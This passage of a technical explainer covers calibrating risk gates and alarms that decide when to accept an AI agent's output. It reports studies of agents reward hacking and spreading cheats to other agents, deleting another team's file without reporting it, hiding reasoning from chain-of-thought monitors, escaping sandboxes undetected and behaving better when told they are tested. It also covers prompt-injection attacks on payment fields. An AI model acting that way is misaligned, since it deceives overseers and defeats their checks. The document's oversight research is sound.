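per run. Dividing ln 20, about 3.0, by this growth gives the approximate wait. The growth is 0.0925 at a failure rate of 20%, so the alarm takes about 32 runs. At 10%, the growth is 0.0206 and the wait is about 145 runs. Actual waits vary widely, and their average is somewhat longer because the last failure usually carries M past 20.

### Failures the alarm can miss

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect a real increase in failures. With η = 1, M tends to shrink whenever the failure rate is below about 7.1%. An agent with a 6% accepted-failure risk exceeds its 5% target but would probably never set off the alarm. Over 1,000 audited runs, as many as 75 accepted failures could occur without an alarm.

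A smaller bet can detect a smaller increase, but it takes longer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which applies this type of alarm to the theft of model weights, gives the bet that makes M grow fastest. In the notation used here, that bet is η = (r − α)/[α(1 − α)] for a true failure rate r. The table compares the approximate waits for α = δ = 0.05.

| True accepted-failure risk | Best η | Wait with the best η | Wait with η = 1 |
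|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.21 | 3,000 runs | Probably no alarm |
| 10% | 1.05 | 145 runs | 145 runs |
| 20% | 3.16 | 21 runs | 32 runs |

The company doesn't know the true rate in advance, but it can run several alarms with different bets and average their values. Ville's inequality still applies, because the average also starts at 1 and its expected value can't grow while the risk stays within the target. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses such an average and proves an upper bound on the excess failures that can occur before the alarm. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the monitoring period's length, so some excess can always go undetected.

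A long good record also delays detection. After 200 runs with a 2% failure rate, M would typically have fallen to about 0.0006. If the rate then jumped to 20%, the alarm would take about 112 runs instead of 32. The company could reset M to 1 every month, but each reset adds another false-alarm probability of up to 5%. Over twelve independent months, the probability of at least one false alarm could reach 46%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off between false alarms and delay.

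### When there are scores but no audits

The alarm needs audited outcomes, but live operation often provides only scores. Stopped runs need no audit, because R is 0 for them whatever the agent did. Accepted runs do need audits, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that checking a model's output can be expensive and may require experts. If the accountant audits a random tenth of the company's invoices, 145 audits correspond to about 1,450 invoices. At a 10% accepted-failure risk, about 145 wrong payments would typically go out before the alarm.

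Replacing the accountant with a model judge would be quicker, but the alarm would then track the judge's verdicts. Suppose the gate accepts everything and exactly 5% of runs fail. A judge with the error rates Dubey measured would flag 7.7% of runs, including false positives. With η = 1, this would eventually set off the alarm even though the agent meets its target. The judge catches only 18% of failures caused by corrupted context, so if such failures then doubled the failure rate to 10%, the flagged share would rise only to 8.3%.

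Opoku and Banahene propose checking the alarm after each step, so that it can stop a run before the final answer. This raises the same problem, because an audited outcome is rarely available at that point. If a score is used instead, the bound on false alarms holds only if the average score also stays within the target during acceptable operation.

### Visible reasoning is becoming a weaker signal

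Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task. An invoice agent might write that it found only last year's contract and will use it anyway, which would give a monitor a clear warning before the payment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps,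 solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models hide anything in ordinary use.

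The trend may well continue as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write.

If a gate's score is based on the agent's reasoning, the effect of a new model depends on when the operator calibrates the gate. If the invoice company calibrates on audited runs of the new model, failures that leave no trace in the text will get low scores, so the threshold has to be lower and the gate will stop more sound payments. If the company keeps the old threshold, more failures will get through. Suppose 36 of the 71 wrong payments that the gate would have stopped had high scores only because the agent wrote about its doubts. If a new model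 made the same mistakes without writing about its doubts, accepted failures under the old threshold would rise from 49 to 85 in 999 runs, or 8.5%.

The reasoning may also be missing. According to Astra's model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from the user API during long simulated cyber tasks. A layer that treats missing text as risky would stop most such runs, but treating it as harmless would remove the layer's warning signal.

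A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can miss misbehaviour. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped the weakest sandboxes undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

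Most upstream errors involve no concealment, and evidence of them often exists outside the model's text. The invoice company can check the retrieved contract's date and version against its own register even if the agent writes down none of its reasoning.

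## Which harms the layer can bound, and at what price

The case for an accept-or-intervene layer rests on four premises. Auditors can measure the agent's failure rate. The risk score at least partly separates failures from successes. The audited runs are representative of future runs. Sending a stopped run to the fallback produces a better result than accepting it would have. If all four hold, an operator can keep accepted failures below a chosen level without retraining the agent or knowing why it fails.

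The guarantee requires only correct audits and representative runs. The score and the fallback determine how useful the layer is. We assume for now that past runs represent future ones.

### Measuring how often the agent fails

An agent's own estimate of its success is a poor substitute for an audit. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Kotte found that models' average confidence was between 74% and 97% on tasks where their actual error ranged from 3% to 80%.

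Auditors make mistakes too, and the direction of their mistakes matters more than the number. When *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, the share of questions the system answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, and violations of the risk limit fell from 11% to zero. *IntroConformal* (2026), which calibrates a filter for models' claims about images, reports the same pattern. With 15% of labels flipped, the true error fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%.

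The invoice company's figures show why random labeling mistakes make a gate stricter. At a threshold of 0.6, the gate would have accepted 49 wrong payments and 771 correct ones. If the accountant mislabels a random tenth of these payments, about five wrong ones look correct but about 77 correct ones look wrong, so the recorded failures rise from 49 to about 121. Even at a threshold of 0.2, the count would be about 58, and none of the five candidate thresholds would meet the 5% target.

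Mistakes that consistently hide failures are more dangerous, as described earlier. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on web agents in which rule-based checkers reported too few successes and language-model judges reported too many. A language-model judge used as the auditor would therefore tend to miss failures, which raises the threshold.

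A large calibration set can also contain less evidence than its size suggests. When many agents attempt the same task, they often succeed or fail together, because success depends mostly on how hard the task is. Gan and colleagues estimated that 520 terminal sessions on 13 tasks carried as much information as 30 independent runs.

On another collection, with 32 tasks, a standard method that ignores this dependence let a model judge decide 98% of the runs, with a stated 95% confidence that at most 20% of those decisions would be wrong. When Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks at random, the error exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the draws, more than the 5% the method allows. Their remedy redraws whole tasks during calibration. It broke its guarantee in at most 1% of simulated trials, but that guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the number of tasks grows. The methods they tried with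 guarantees proven for small samples certified nothing on any of the seven collections.

The invoice company could have the same problem if one outdated contract causes errors in every invoice from a supplier. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 50 suppliers, about 20 invoices each and a correlation of 0.5, the 999 invoices would count as about 95 independent ones.

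### Separating failures in time

Most of the scores for complete runs described earlier had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) got 0.85 with a simpler score, the agent's stated confidence at the last step. They tested five open-weight models on long research tasks and had each agent state its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The last step's confidence was the best predictor of a wrong answer.

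The same signal was nearly useless earlier in a run. Halfway through, no measure tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining five measures did not help. Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, agents abandoned their line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and confidence in an abandoned search is weak evidence about the final answer.

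The layer therefore suits tasks in which the agent does no harm until it hands over its work. An invoice agent can find the contract, calculate the sum, state its confidence and wait for the layer's decision before it pays. If an agent emails customers or deletes files along the way, the layer must decide at each of those steps, when the evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues also counted only wrong final answers as failures, so their 0.85 doesn't show that confidence can reveal an upstream error when the result looks plausible.

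A gate needs a guarantee for acceptance, but accepting runs may be harder to justify than rejecting them. Gan and colleagues concentrate on automatic rejection, where a judge marks a run as failed, because that is where their data supported useful guarantees.

### The minimum number of stops

Even a perfect score has a price. Suppose the operator wants a failure rate of at most α among accepted runs, and the gate stops a share s of all runs. The accepted runs then contain at most α(1 − s) failures, as a share of all runs. The stopped runs contain at most s, which happens if every one of them would have failed. Together they have to account for the base failure rate μ:

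μ ≤ α(1 − s) + s.

Solving for s gives

s ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For the invoice company, with μ = 12% and α = 5%, the gate has to stop at least about 7.4% of outputs, whatever score or statistical method it uses. Kotte, who derives this minimum, gives the example of a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from news text with an error rate of 24%. To get the error rate among accepted outputs down to 10%, the gate has to stop at least 15.6% of outputs.

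The next table shows the floor for a 10% target on four of Kotte's tasks. Each cell gives the model's error without a gate, then the minimum share of outputs a gate must stop.

| Task | 3-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | 42%, 35.6% | 24%, 15.6% |
| Trivia questions | 55%, 50.0% | 27%, 18.9% |
| Questions from Google searches | 84%, 82.2% | 70%, 66.7% |
| Humanities exams | 35%, 27.8% | 17%, 7.8% |

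A better model lowers the floor on every task, which better calibration can't do. Current frontier models would have lower floors on these tasks, but operators also give them harder work.

Real gates stop more than the minimum because their scores rank some sound runs as riskier than some failed ones. Of the company's five thresholds, 0.4 is the highest at which no more than 5% of the accepted past payments were wrong. It stops 30% of payments, about four times the minimum. Requiring 90% confidence that the target is met raises the share stopped to 50%. With an uninformative score, the failure rate among accepted runs would stay at 12% at any threshold, so the company could meet the 5% target only by stopping every run.

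Some interventions can also reduce risk further than the target requires. In a stress test with worsening retrieval and tools, Opoku and Banahene set a target of 8% for accepted-failure risk. Their whole-run gates stopped 81% to 85% of runs and had a risk of 0.3% to 0.4%. A gate that scored only the user's request also met the target, with a risk of 5.0%, and stopped 79% of runs.

### How often the data supported a guarantee

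At targets from 5% to 20%, Kotte's best method certified only 80 of the 716 combinations mentioned earlier, or 11%. Seventy-two of these were among the 88 combinations in which the loss varied little, typically because the model was nearly always right. The method certified only eight of the other 628, so the guarantee was hardest to get on the tasks where it would have been most useful.

Loosening the target helped only a little. With a 40% target, Kotte could certify 28% of the combinations for extracting names, 19% for multiple choice and 13% for answering questions. An operator might use such a limit to sort work for later review, but hardly to release payments.

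The certificates themselves rarely failed. Over five random splits of the data, one of 409 exceeded its target on the test set.

Kotte also tested thresholds that were tuned on the same past data but had no guarantee. These missed a 10% target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings and stopped about 85% to 87% of outputs. The certified thresholds never missed in this comparison and stopped 7.5% of outputs. The certified figures cover only the combinations that passed, which were mostly the easy ones, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. A 90% confidence level also allows a miss one time in ten, which is about as often as the tuned thresholds missed.

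The comparison is therefore weak evidence that calibration produces safer thresholds. The clearer benefit of calibration is that the operator learns before deployment when the data can't support a target, which trial-and-error tuning doesn't show.

### Choosing among safe thresholds by cost

Opoku and Banahene's rule for choosing among safe thresholds can also be expressed in money. Suppose a review costs the invoice company €5, a wrong payment costs €50 on average, and reviewers correct every error they receive. The table shows what happens to the 999 past invoices each time the company raises the threshold.

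| Threshold raised to | Extra payments accepted | Of these, wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 2.0% | €2,995 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 9.0% | €2,895 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 17.5% | €3,345 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 31.0% | €4,395 |
| 1.0 | 79 | 50.6% | €6,000 |

Raising the threshold saves money as long as fewer than one in ten of the extra payments accepted is wrong, because a review costs a tenth as much as an error. As before, the cheapest choice is 0.4, although the 5% target on accepted-failure risk would allow 0.6. If a review cost €20, the cheapest choice would be 0.8, but the target rules that out, so the company would have to use 0.6.

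Kotte suggests setting the target failure rate among accepted runs to the cost of a stop divided by the cost of an error. This is too lenient, because the ratio applies to the riskiest payments the gate accepts, and the average failure rate over all accepted payments is much lower. Here the ratio is 10%, and a threshold of 0.8 would meet the target because only 8.7% of accepted payments are wrong. But that threshold would cost €4,395, about 50% more than a threshold of 0.4.

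The result also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, even the riskiest 79 payments would not be worth reviewing at €5 each.

### Qualifying a whole workflow

READY, the framework by Chatrath and colleagues, includes the fallback in the target. It looks for the cheapest oversight policy under which the agent and its reviewers together reach a required reliability,

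R = ca + (1 − c)h.

Here c is the share of cases the gate accepts, a is the success rate of accepted cases, and h is the success rate of cases that go to a person. The operator runs the agent on a sample of cases, picks the cheapest suitable threshold on one half, then freezes it and checks it on the other. The policy qualifies if a 95% lower confidence limit on R reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, using each agent's stated confidence as the score. To allow for luck in picking the threshold, they required the result on the first half to be five percentage points above the target. The table shows four of the systems at a target of 76%.

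| System | Accuracy without review | AUROC of confidence | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more reviews because its confidence is a weaker signal of its errors. GLM-5.2 fails to qualify even though its estimate is above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five values, none of which gave a usable threshold, so it qualifies only by sending everything to a person.

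A better score can require more reviews at a given target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 systems, at 0.71, but needed reviews in 61.9% of cases. MiniMax-M3, with the same accuracy and a lower AUROC, needed them in 33.9%. Qwen's stated values had a gap near the target, so the next available threshold was much stricter than necessary.

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review succeeds 90% of the time, and their reliability figures depend on that assumption. They report that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers got 67.7% of cases right, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. The figures imply that about 16% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts accepted without review were wrong, so the target for qualifying is fairly modest.

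### When the average hides a dangerous group

A limit on the average failure rate permits much higher rates in small groups. If a group makes up a share p of all cases, an overall limit of α allows a failure rate of up to α/p within that group. The invoice company could meet its 5% target even if every payment to a group of suppliers were wrong, as long as the group accounted for no more than 5% of invoices and the gate accepted no other errors.

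*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in tool calls. A call to a payment tool has several fields, such as the recipient's account, the amount and a message. Text from an incoming email may properly influence the message but should never change the account. Rahman and colleagues sorted fields by role and gave each role its own threshold and limit. Their score compares how similar a field is to untrusted text with how similar it is to the user's request.

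The method was tested on recorded runs of six models from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that use hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent. Fields that specify where an action goes, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit over all fields would therefore permit violations in up to about 8% of these destination fields. In one test with GPT-4o, a gate with an overall limit of 10% let through violations in 10.5% of destination fields, while separate thresholds let through none. In a test on InjecAgent with GPT-4o-mini, the gate allowed violations in only 2.9% of all fields, well within the 10% limit, but let through every attack on a recipient or account.

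Each separate limit needs its own calibration data. A 1% limit on password-like fields needs at least 99 of them, but the calibration sets held between 0 and 22. Rahman and colleagues pooled these fields with recipients and commands to reach a usable number. A limit on the pool is again an average, so it permits a higher rate among passwords alone.

The protection also disrupted legitimate work. Without a defence, agents completed 35.1% of tasks and attackers succeeded in 39.7% of attempts. With separate thresholds, no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when the software rejected suspicious calls and 25.2% when it restored the user's original values. The software blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. These estimates come from replaying old runs, so they don't account for agents that notice a block and recover.

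A limit on the overall violation rate can also fail to protect against rare attacks. In these benchmarks, attackers had targeted about nine in ten of the recipient and account fields, but in ordinary use they might target one in 1,000. A gate that let every such attack through would then have a violation rate of 0.1%, well within a 1% limit. The operator can instead calibrate on attacked fields only, which limits the share of attacks that get through, however common they are.

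Counting failures also ignores their size. A €10 overpayment and a €100,000 one each count as one failure. The company could record each loss as a share of some maximum and calibrate on that, but this would still limit only the average loss. READY lets an operator add a separate limit on the worst outcomes, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, but the clinical study counts all wrong verdicts equally.

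The method by Rahman and colleagues covers the values in a tool call. Its calculation leaves out harm from choosing the wrong tool, making calls in the wrong order or failing to take a needed action. For example, an invoice agent that never pays a supplier will look safe if auditors check only the payments it made.

### Rare harms and large volumes

Bounding rare harms takes an impractical number of audits. Under the calibration rule, a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 audited runs with no accepted failures. A single accepted failure raises this to 1,999,999. At ten minutes per audit, even the smaller number would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 years of one person's work. A guarantee with 95% confidence would require about three million audited runs with no accepted failures.

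Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds the same limit in safety tests of models. Kaur asks how much a test with no harmful outputs should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. For a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 in favor of the lower rate. For 1 in 10,000, it shifts them by less than 3%. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result still shifts the odds by less than a factor of two for rates below about 1 in 72,000.

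Kaur also suggests getting around this with tests that dangerous systems usually fail and safe ones usually pass. If a test produced harm in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system and 10% on a safe one, a single clean attempt would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

An operator could apply this to a gate by planting failures. Suppose the invoice company wants the gate to accept a payment to a fraudster's account in at most one in a million runs. It could show that the agent attempts such a payment in at most 1 in 10,000 runs, and that the gate misses at most 1% of attempts. Showing each at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 audited runs with no attempt, and 299 planted attempts, all of which the gate stops. But the planted attempts have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and no calculation can establish that.

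Even a low limit on the failure rate can allow many failures when volume is high. At a million actions a day, a limit of 0.1% allows an average of 1,000 accepted failures a day. That may be tolerable for misfiled receipts, but not for wrong drug doses. The limit also doesn't restrict when the failures happen. If every action failed on one day in 1,000 and none failed on the other days, the average would still be 1,000 failures a day.

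For harms that must never happen, a hard restriction is more dependable than a threshold. If the bank refuses any payment above €10,000 from the agent's account, the agent can't make a larger one, whatever the risk score. Within such restrictions, the layer is best suited to errors that are frequent enough to measure and minor enough to tolerate at the target rate. Even for these errors, no number of past runs can guarantee that rate if the agent or an attacker behaves differently once the layer is in use.

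## How a change in the deployment population breaks the guarantee

Suppose the invoice company's currency tool starts returning out-of-date exchange rates. The tool still reports success, the rates look plausible, and the risk scores don't change. The gate now accepts 98 wrong payments in every 999 invoices instead of 49, which raises the accepted-failure risk to 9.8%, almost twice the 5% target. About 12% of accepted payments are wrong, the same share as when the company had no gate. The gate still stops 179 payments, so its own figures show nothing unusual.

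The company calibrated correctly, but the guarantee assumed that new runs would be exchangeable with the 999 audited ones, and runs with the faulty tool are not.

### What can change after calibration

If runs are sorted into bands by score, the accepted-failure risk is the sum, over the accepted bands, of each band's share of runs times its failure rate. The faulty tool raised the failure rates without changing the shares. A new mix of requests can change the shares even if the failure rate in each band stays the same.

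Suppose the company buys a competitor whose contracts are more complicated, so that more invoices get middling scores.

| Risk score | Failure rate | Share of past runs | Share of new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 2.0% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 9.0% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 17.5% | 12% | 30% |
| Above 0.6 | Stopped | 18% | 10% |

The agent is as reliable as before within each band, but the accepted-failure risk rises from 4.9% to about 8.6%. The gate also stops 10% of payments instead of 18%. A manager who watches only the intervention rate would think the agent had improved.

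New tools and documents can change what a score means. If the score depends on the confidence the search tool reports, a new search tool that reports higher confidence but is no more accurate will lower the scores of good and bad runs alike. If every score fell by 0.2, the old threshold of 0.6 would accept runs that used to score up to 0.8. In the company's records, that would be 80 accepted failures, or 8.0%.

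People may also adapt to the gate. A supplier who pads invoices may notice that large ones get stopped and start sending several small ones instead. The padded invoices then look like harmless ones and get low scores. This kind of change is especially troublesome because it moves failures into the low-scoring cases that the gate accepts.

Agents can adapt too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, on agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, while their team's shared record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with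 a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A gate that stops a bad run can therefore still make later runs worse if other agents can still read that run. Vaid's results also cast doubt on calibrating with agents that work alone when the deployed agents will share a record, because agents that share a record may fail far more often even with the same model and task.

### Why a threshold does not carry over to another model

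Replacing the model can change both the scores and the failure rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, shows how much failure rates can differ. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

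Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Rates also differed between models from the same developer. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

Suppose an operator calibrates a gate on Gemini 4 Neon, and the gate lets through half of the cheating runs. The accepted-failure risk is then 4.0%, within a 5% target. If the operator switches to Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the gate still misses half, the risk rises to 9.3%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash it is 31.4%. Switching to GPT-6.2 Astra would lower it to 0.4%, but the operator would probably review many runs unnecessarily. The missed share is unlikely to stay at one half, because a new model can fail in ways that the score detects better or worse. For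 example, Dubey's monitor caught only 4.8% of failures on another project's runs at its old setting.

The smaller differences are uncertain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and its upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's figure. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to tempt agents into cheating, so these rates don't predict how often agents would cheat on invoices.

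A model's failure rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative tests on a different cheating benchmark, where Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%. An operator therefore can't use a model's published failure rate to adjust the threshold.

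Even a change of prompt can make old calibration data unrepresentative. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure. A risk score based on suspicious web searches would therefore have become less useful, even though the overall cheating rate fell.

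Calibration runs may also differ from live ones from the start. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model's rate of shortcuts in one environment fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If an operator audits runs that the model can identify as tests, the measured failure rate could be a fifth of the real one. The experiment doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 identifies a test without being told. The invoice company avoided the problem by calibrating on real payments.

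### Reweighting old runs

When only the mix of runs has changed, the company can still use the old audits by weighting each old run so that the calibration set has the same mix as current traffic. After the takeover in the example above, each old run with a score between 0.4 and 0.6 would count 2.5 times, because such runs went from 12% to 30% of the total. Each run with a score up to 0.2 would count 0.6 times. The weighted records then show the 8.6% risk at a threshold of 0.6 and a risk of only 3.3% at 0.4, so the company could lower the threshold without auditing any more invoices.

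It would have less evidence to go on, however, because a few heavily weighted runs now matter more than the rest. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of run i. With equal weights, n_eff is simply the number of runs. If one run had all the weight, it would be 1. In the takeover example, the 999 audited runs count as about 696.

Opoku and Banahene's ToolChain-CRC weights old runs by their distance from the current run or group of runs, instead of sorting them into bands. It describes each run by a list of numbers that covers the request, the retrieved evidence, the tool calls and the response. Each old run's weight is proportional to exp(−d/h), where d is its distance. A larger bandwidth h makes the weight fall more slowly with distance.

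A smaller h gives similar invoices a larger share of the weight but reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 99 of the 999 old invoices were in a foreign currency, the current one is too, and the distance between a foreign and a domestic invoice is 1. With h = 1, the effective sample size is 838, but domestic invoices still have 77% of the weight, so the estimate mostly reflects the wrong kind of invoice. With h = 1/3, foreign invoices have 69% of the weight, but the effective sample size falls to 204.

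Opoku and Banahene treat a low effective sample size (n_eff) as a warning that the threshold is fragile, but a high one doesn't show that the old runs resemble the new case. The weights depend only on which old runs are closer than others. If a new kind of invoice is equally far from all 999 old runs, they all get the same weight and n_eff is 999, even though none of them resembles the new invoice.

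Reweighting can't correct for the faulty currency tool either. Current runs look just like the old ones, so the weights stay the same, and the old audits still show 49 accepted failures. Reweighting may make matters worse with the supplier who pads invoices, because when a padded invoice is made to look harmless, most of the weight goes to old invoices that really were harmless.

### The drift bound

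For changes that go beyond the mix of runs, Opoku and Banahene offer a weaker guarantee that depends on how far current runs have moved from the old ones. The operator first picks a threshold at which the weighted share of accepted failures among old runs is at most α − ε, where

ε = √(ln(m/δ) / (2n_eff)).

Here m is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the permitted probability of an unlucky calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the current accepted-failure risk is then at most

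α + L·W₁.

W₁ is the *Wasserstein distance* between the weighted old runs and the current ones. It is the smallest average distance the old runs would have to move to match the current population. L is the most the accepted-failure risk can change per unit of distance. With a 5% target, L = 0.25 and W₁ = 0.2, the limit on that risk is 5% + 0.25 × 0.2 = 10%.

The proof first applies Hoeffding's inequality to all m thresholds at once to show that the margin ε is large enough to cover chance variation in the old runs. This limits the risk to α in a population that looks like the *weighted* old runs. The proof then extends the limit to the current population by assuming that populations of similar runs have similar risk, specifically that the two populations' risks differ by at most L·W₁ at every candidate threshold.

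After the first step alone, none of the company's five thresholds would qualify, even if nothing had changed since calibration. With five thresholds, 90% confidence and 999 equally weighted runs, ε is 4.4%, so at most 0.6% of the old runs could be accepted failures if the 5% target is to be met. The most cautious threshold, 0.2, gives 1.0%. At an effective sample size of 696, ε is 5.3%, which is already above the target.

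The assumption in the second step fails for the faulty currency tool. If the list of numbers that describes a run contains no information about whether the exchange rate was right, W₁ is zero and the bound is 5%, while the true risk is 9.8%. No value of L can fix this, because L is multiplied by W₁. The company could add a comparison with a second source of exchange rates to the description. Faulty runs would then be some distance from the old ones, but the company would have to anticipate this fault to add the comparison.

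The gate also has a sharp cut-off, so it accepts a payment with a score of 0.59 and stops one with a score of 0.61, even if the two are almost identical. If many bad payments moved from just above the threshold to just below it, the accepted-failure risk could jump while W₁ hardly changed. The assumption would then fail for any modest L, even though similar payments are about equally likely to be wrong.

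### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that no method can certify the old risk level after a change without an assumption that links old runs to new ones. For example, two companies could have the same audited runs and the same incoming scores, even though one has a working currency tool and the other a faulty one. A gate that uses only the scores must make the same decisions at both companies, so its risk estimate can't be correct for both. Giving the gate more information about each run helps with this fault, but the same argument applies to any fault that the extra information doesn't reveal.

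Accepted failures can't outnumber accepted runs, so a gate that accepts 5% of runs has an accepted-failure risk of at most 5%, however the tools, users or model have changed. To guarantee that 5% limit against every possible change, an operator has to stop 95% of runs. Accepting more runs under the same guarantee requires assuming that the future will resemble the past in some respect.

### Estimating the bound in practice

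An operator has to estimate both L and W₁. Opoku and Banahene approximate W₁ by the distance between the average of the current runs and the weighted average of the old runs. This distance can't exceed the true W₁ and may be much smaller. For example, if old invoices were all for about €1,000 and new ones are either tiny or for €2,000, the average may not have moved. To estimate L, they compare pairs of old runs or groups of runs, divide the difference in failures by the distance, and take the 90th or 95th percentile. Some pairs will have steeper slopes than that, so this estimate can also be too low. Opoku and Banahene therefore describe the result as a reporting tool and not as a certificate.

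The paper's audit used a stress test in which retrieval and tools get worse. It grouped runs from the first half of the stream into windows of 60 and compared the windows' failure rates and features, which gave a 90th-percentile slope of 0.246. It then calculated a drift margin, the estimated L·W₁ plus ε, for the second half.

The median margin was 0.675, more than eight times the target of 0.08. Adding the two gives an upper bound of about 75% on the share of runs that are accepted failures. The measured share was 0.3%.

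This low risk comes almost entirely from the gate stopping 97.7% of runs, rather than from the bound. Even if every accepted run had failed, accepted failures would have made up only 2.3% of all runs. By these figures, roughly one in eight accepted runs failed, which is more than the 8% a reader might expect from the target.

An operator who saw a margin of 0.675 would know that the old audits no longer supported the threshold and that it was time to collect new ones. Most of the margin came from the estimated distance, since ε would be only about 0.09 even with a thousand thresholds and 99% confidence. The operator could not have seen the problem from the effective sample size of about 705 alone.

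### A test with a live retrieval loop

Opoku and Banahene also tested the full method on an agent that actually retrieved text and called a tool. For each task, the agent decided how to handle the request, searched passages from SQuAD, called a counting tool if necessary, checked whether the passage supported the answer, and answered or stopped. The passages were public, the tool was deterministic, and the test used no commercial language model. In the second half of the stream, they added tasks that needed the tool, added more distracting passages, and weakened retrieval.

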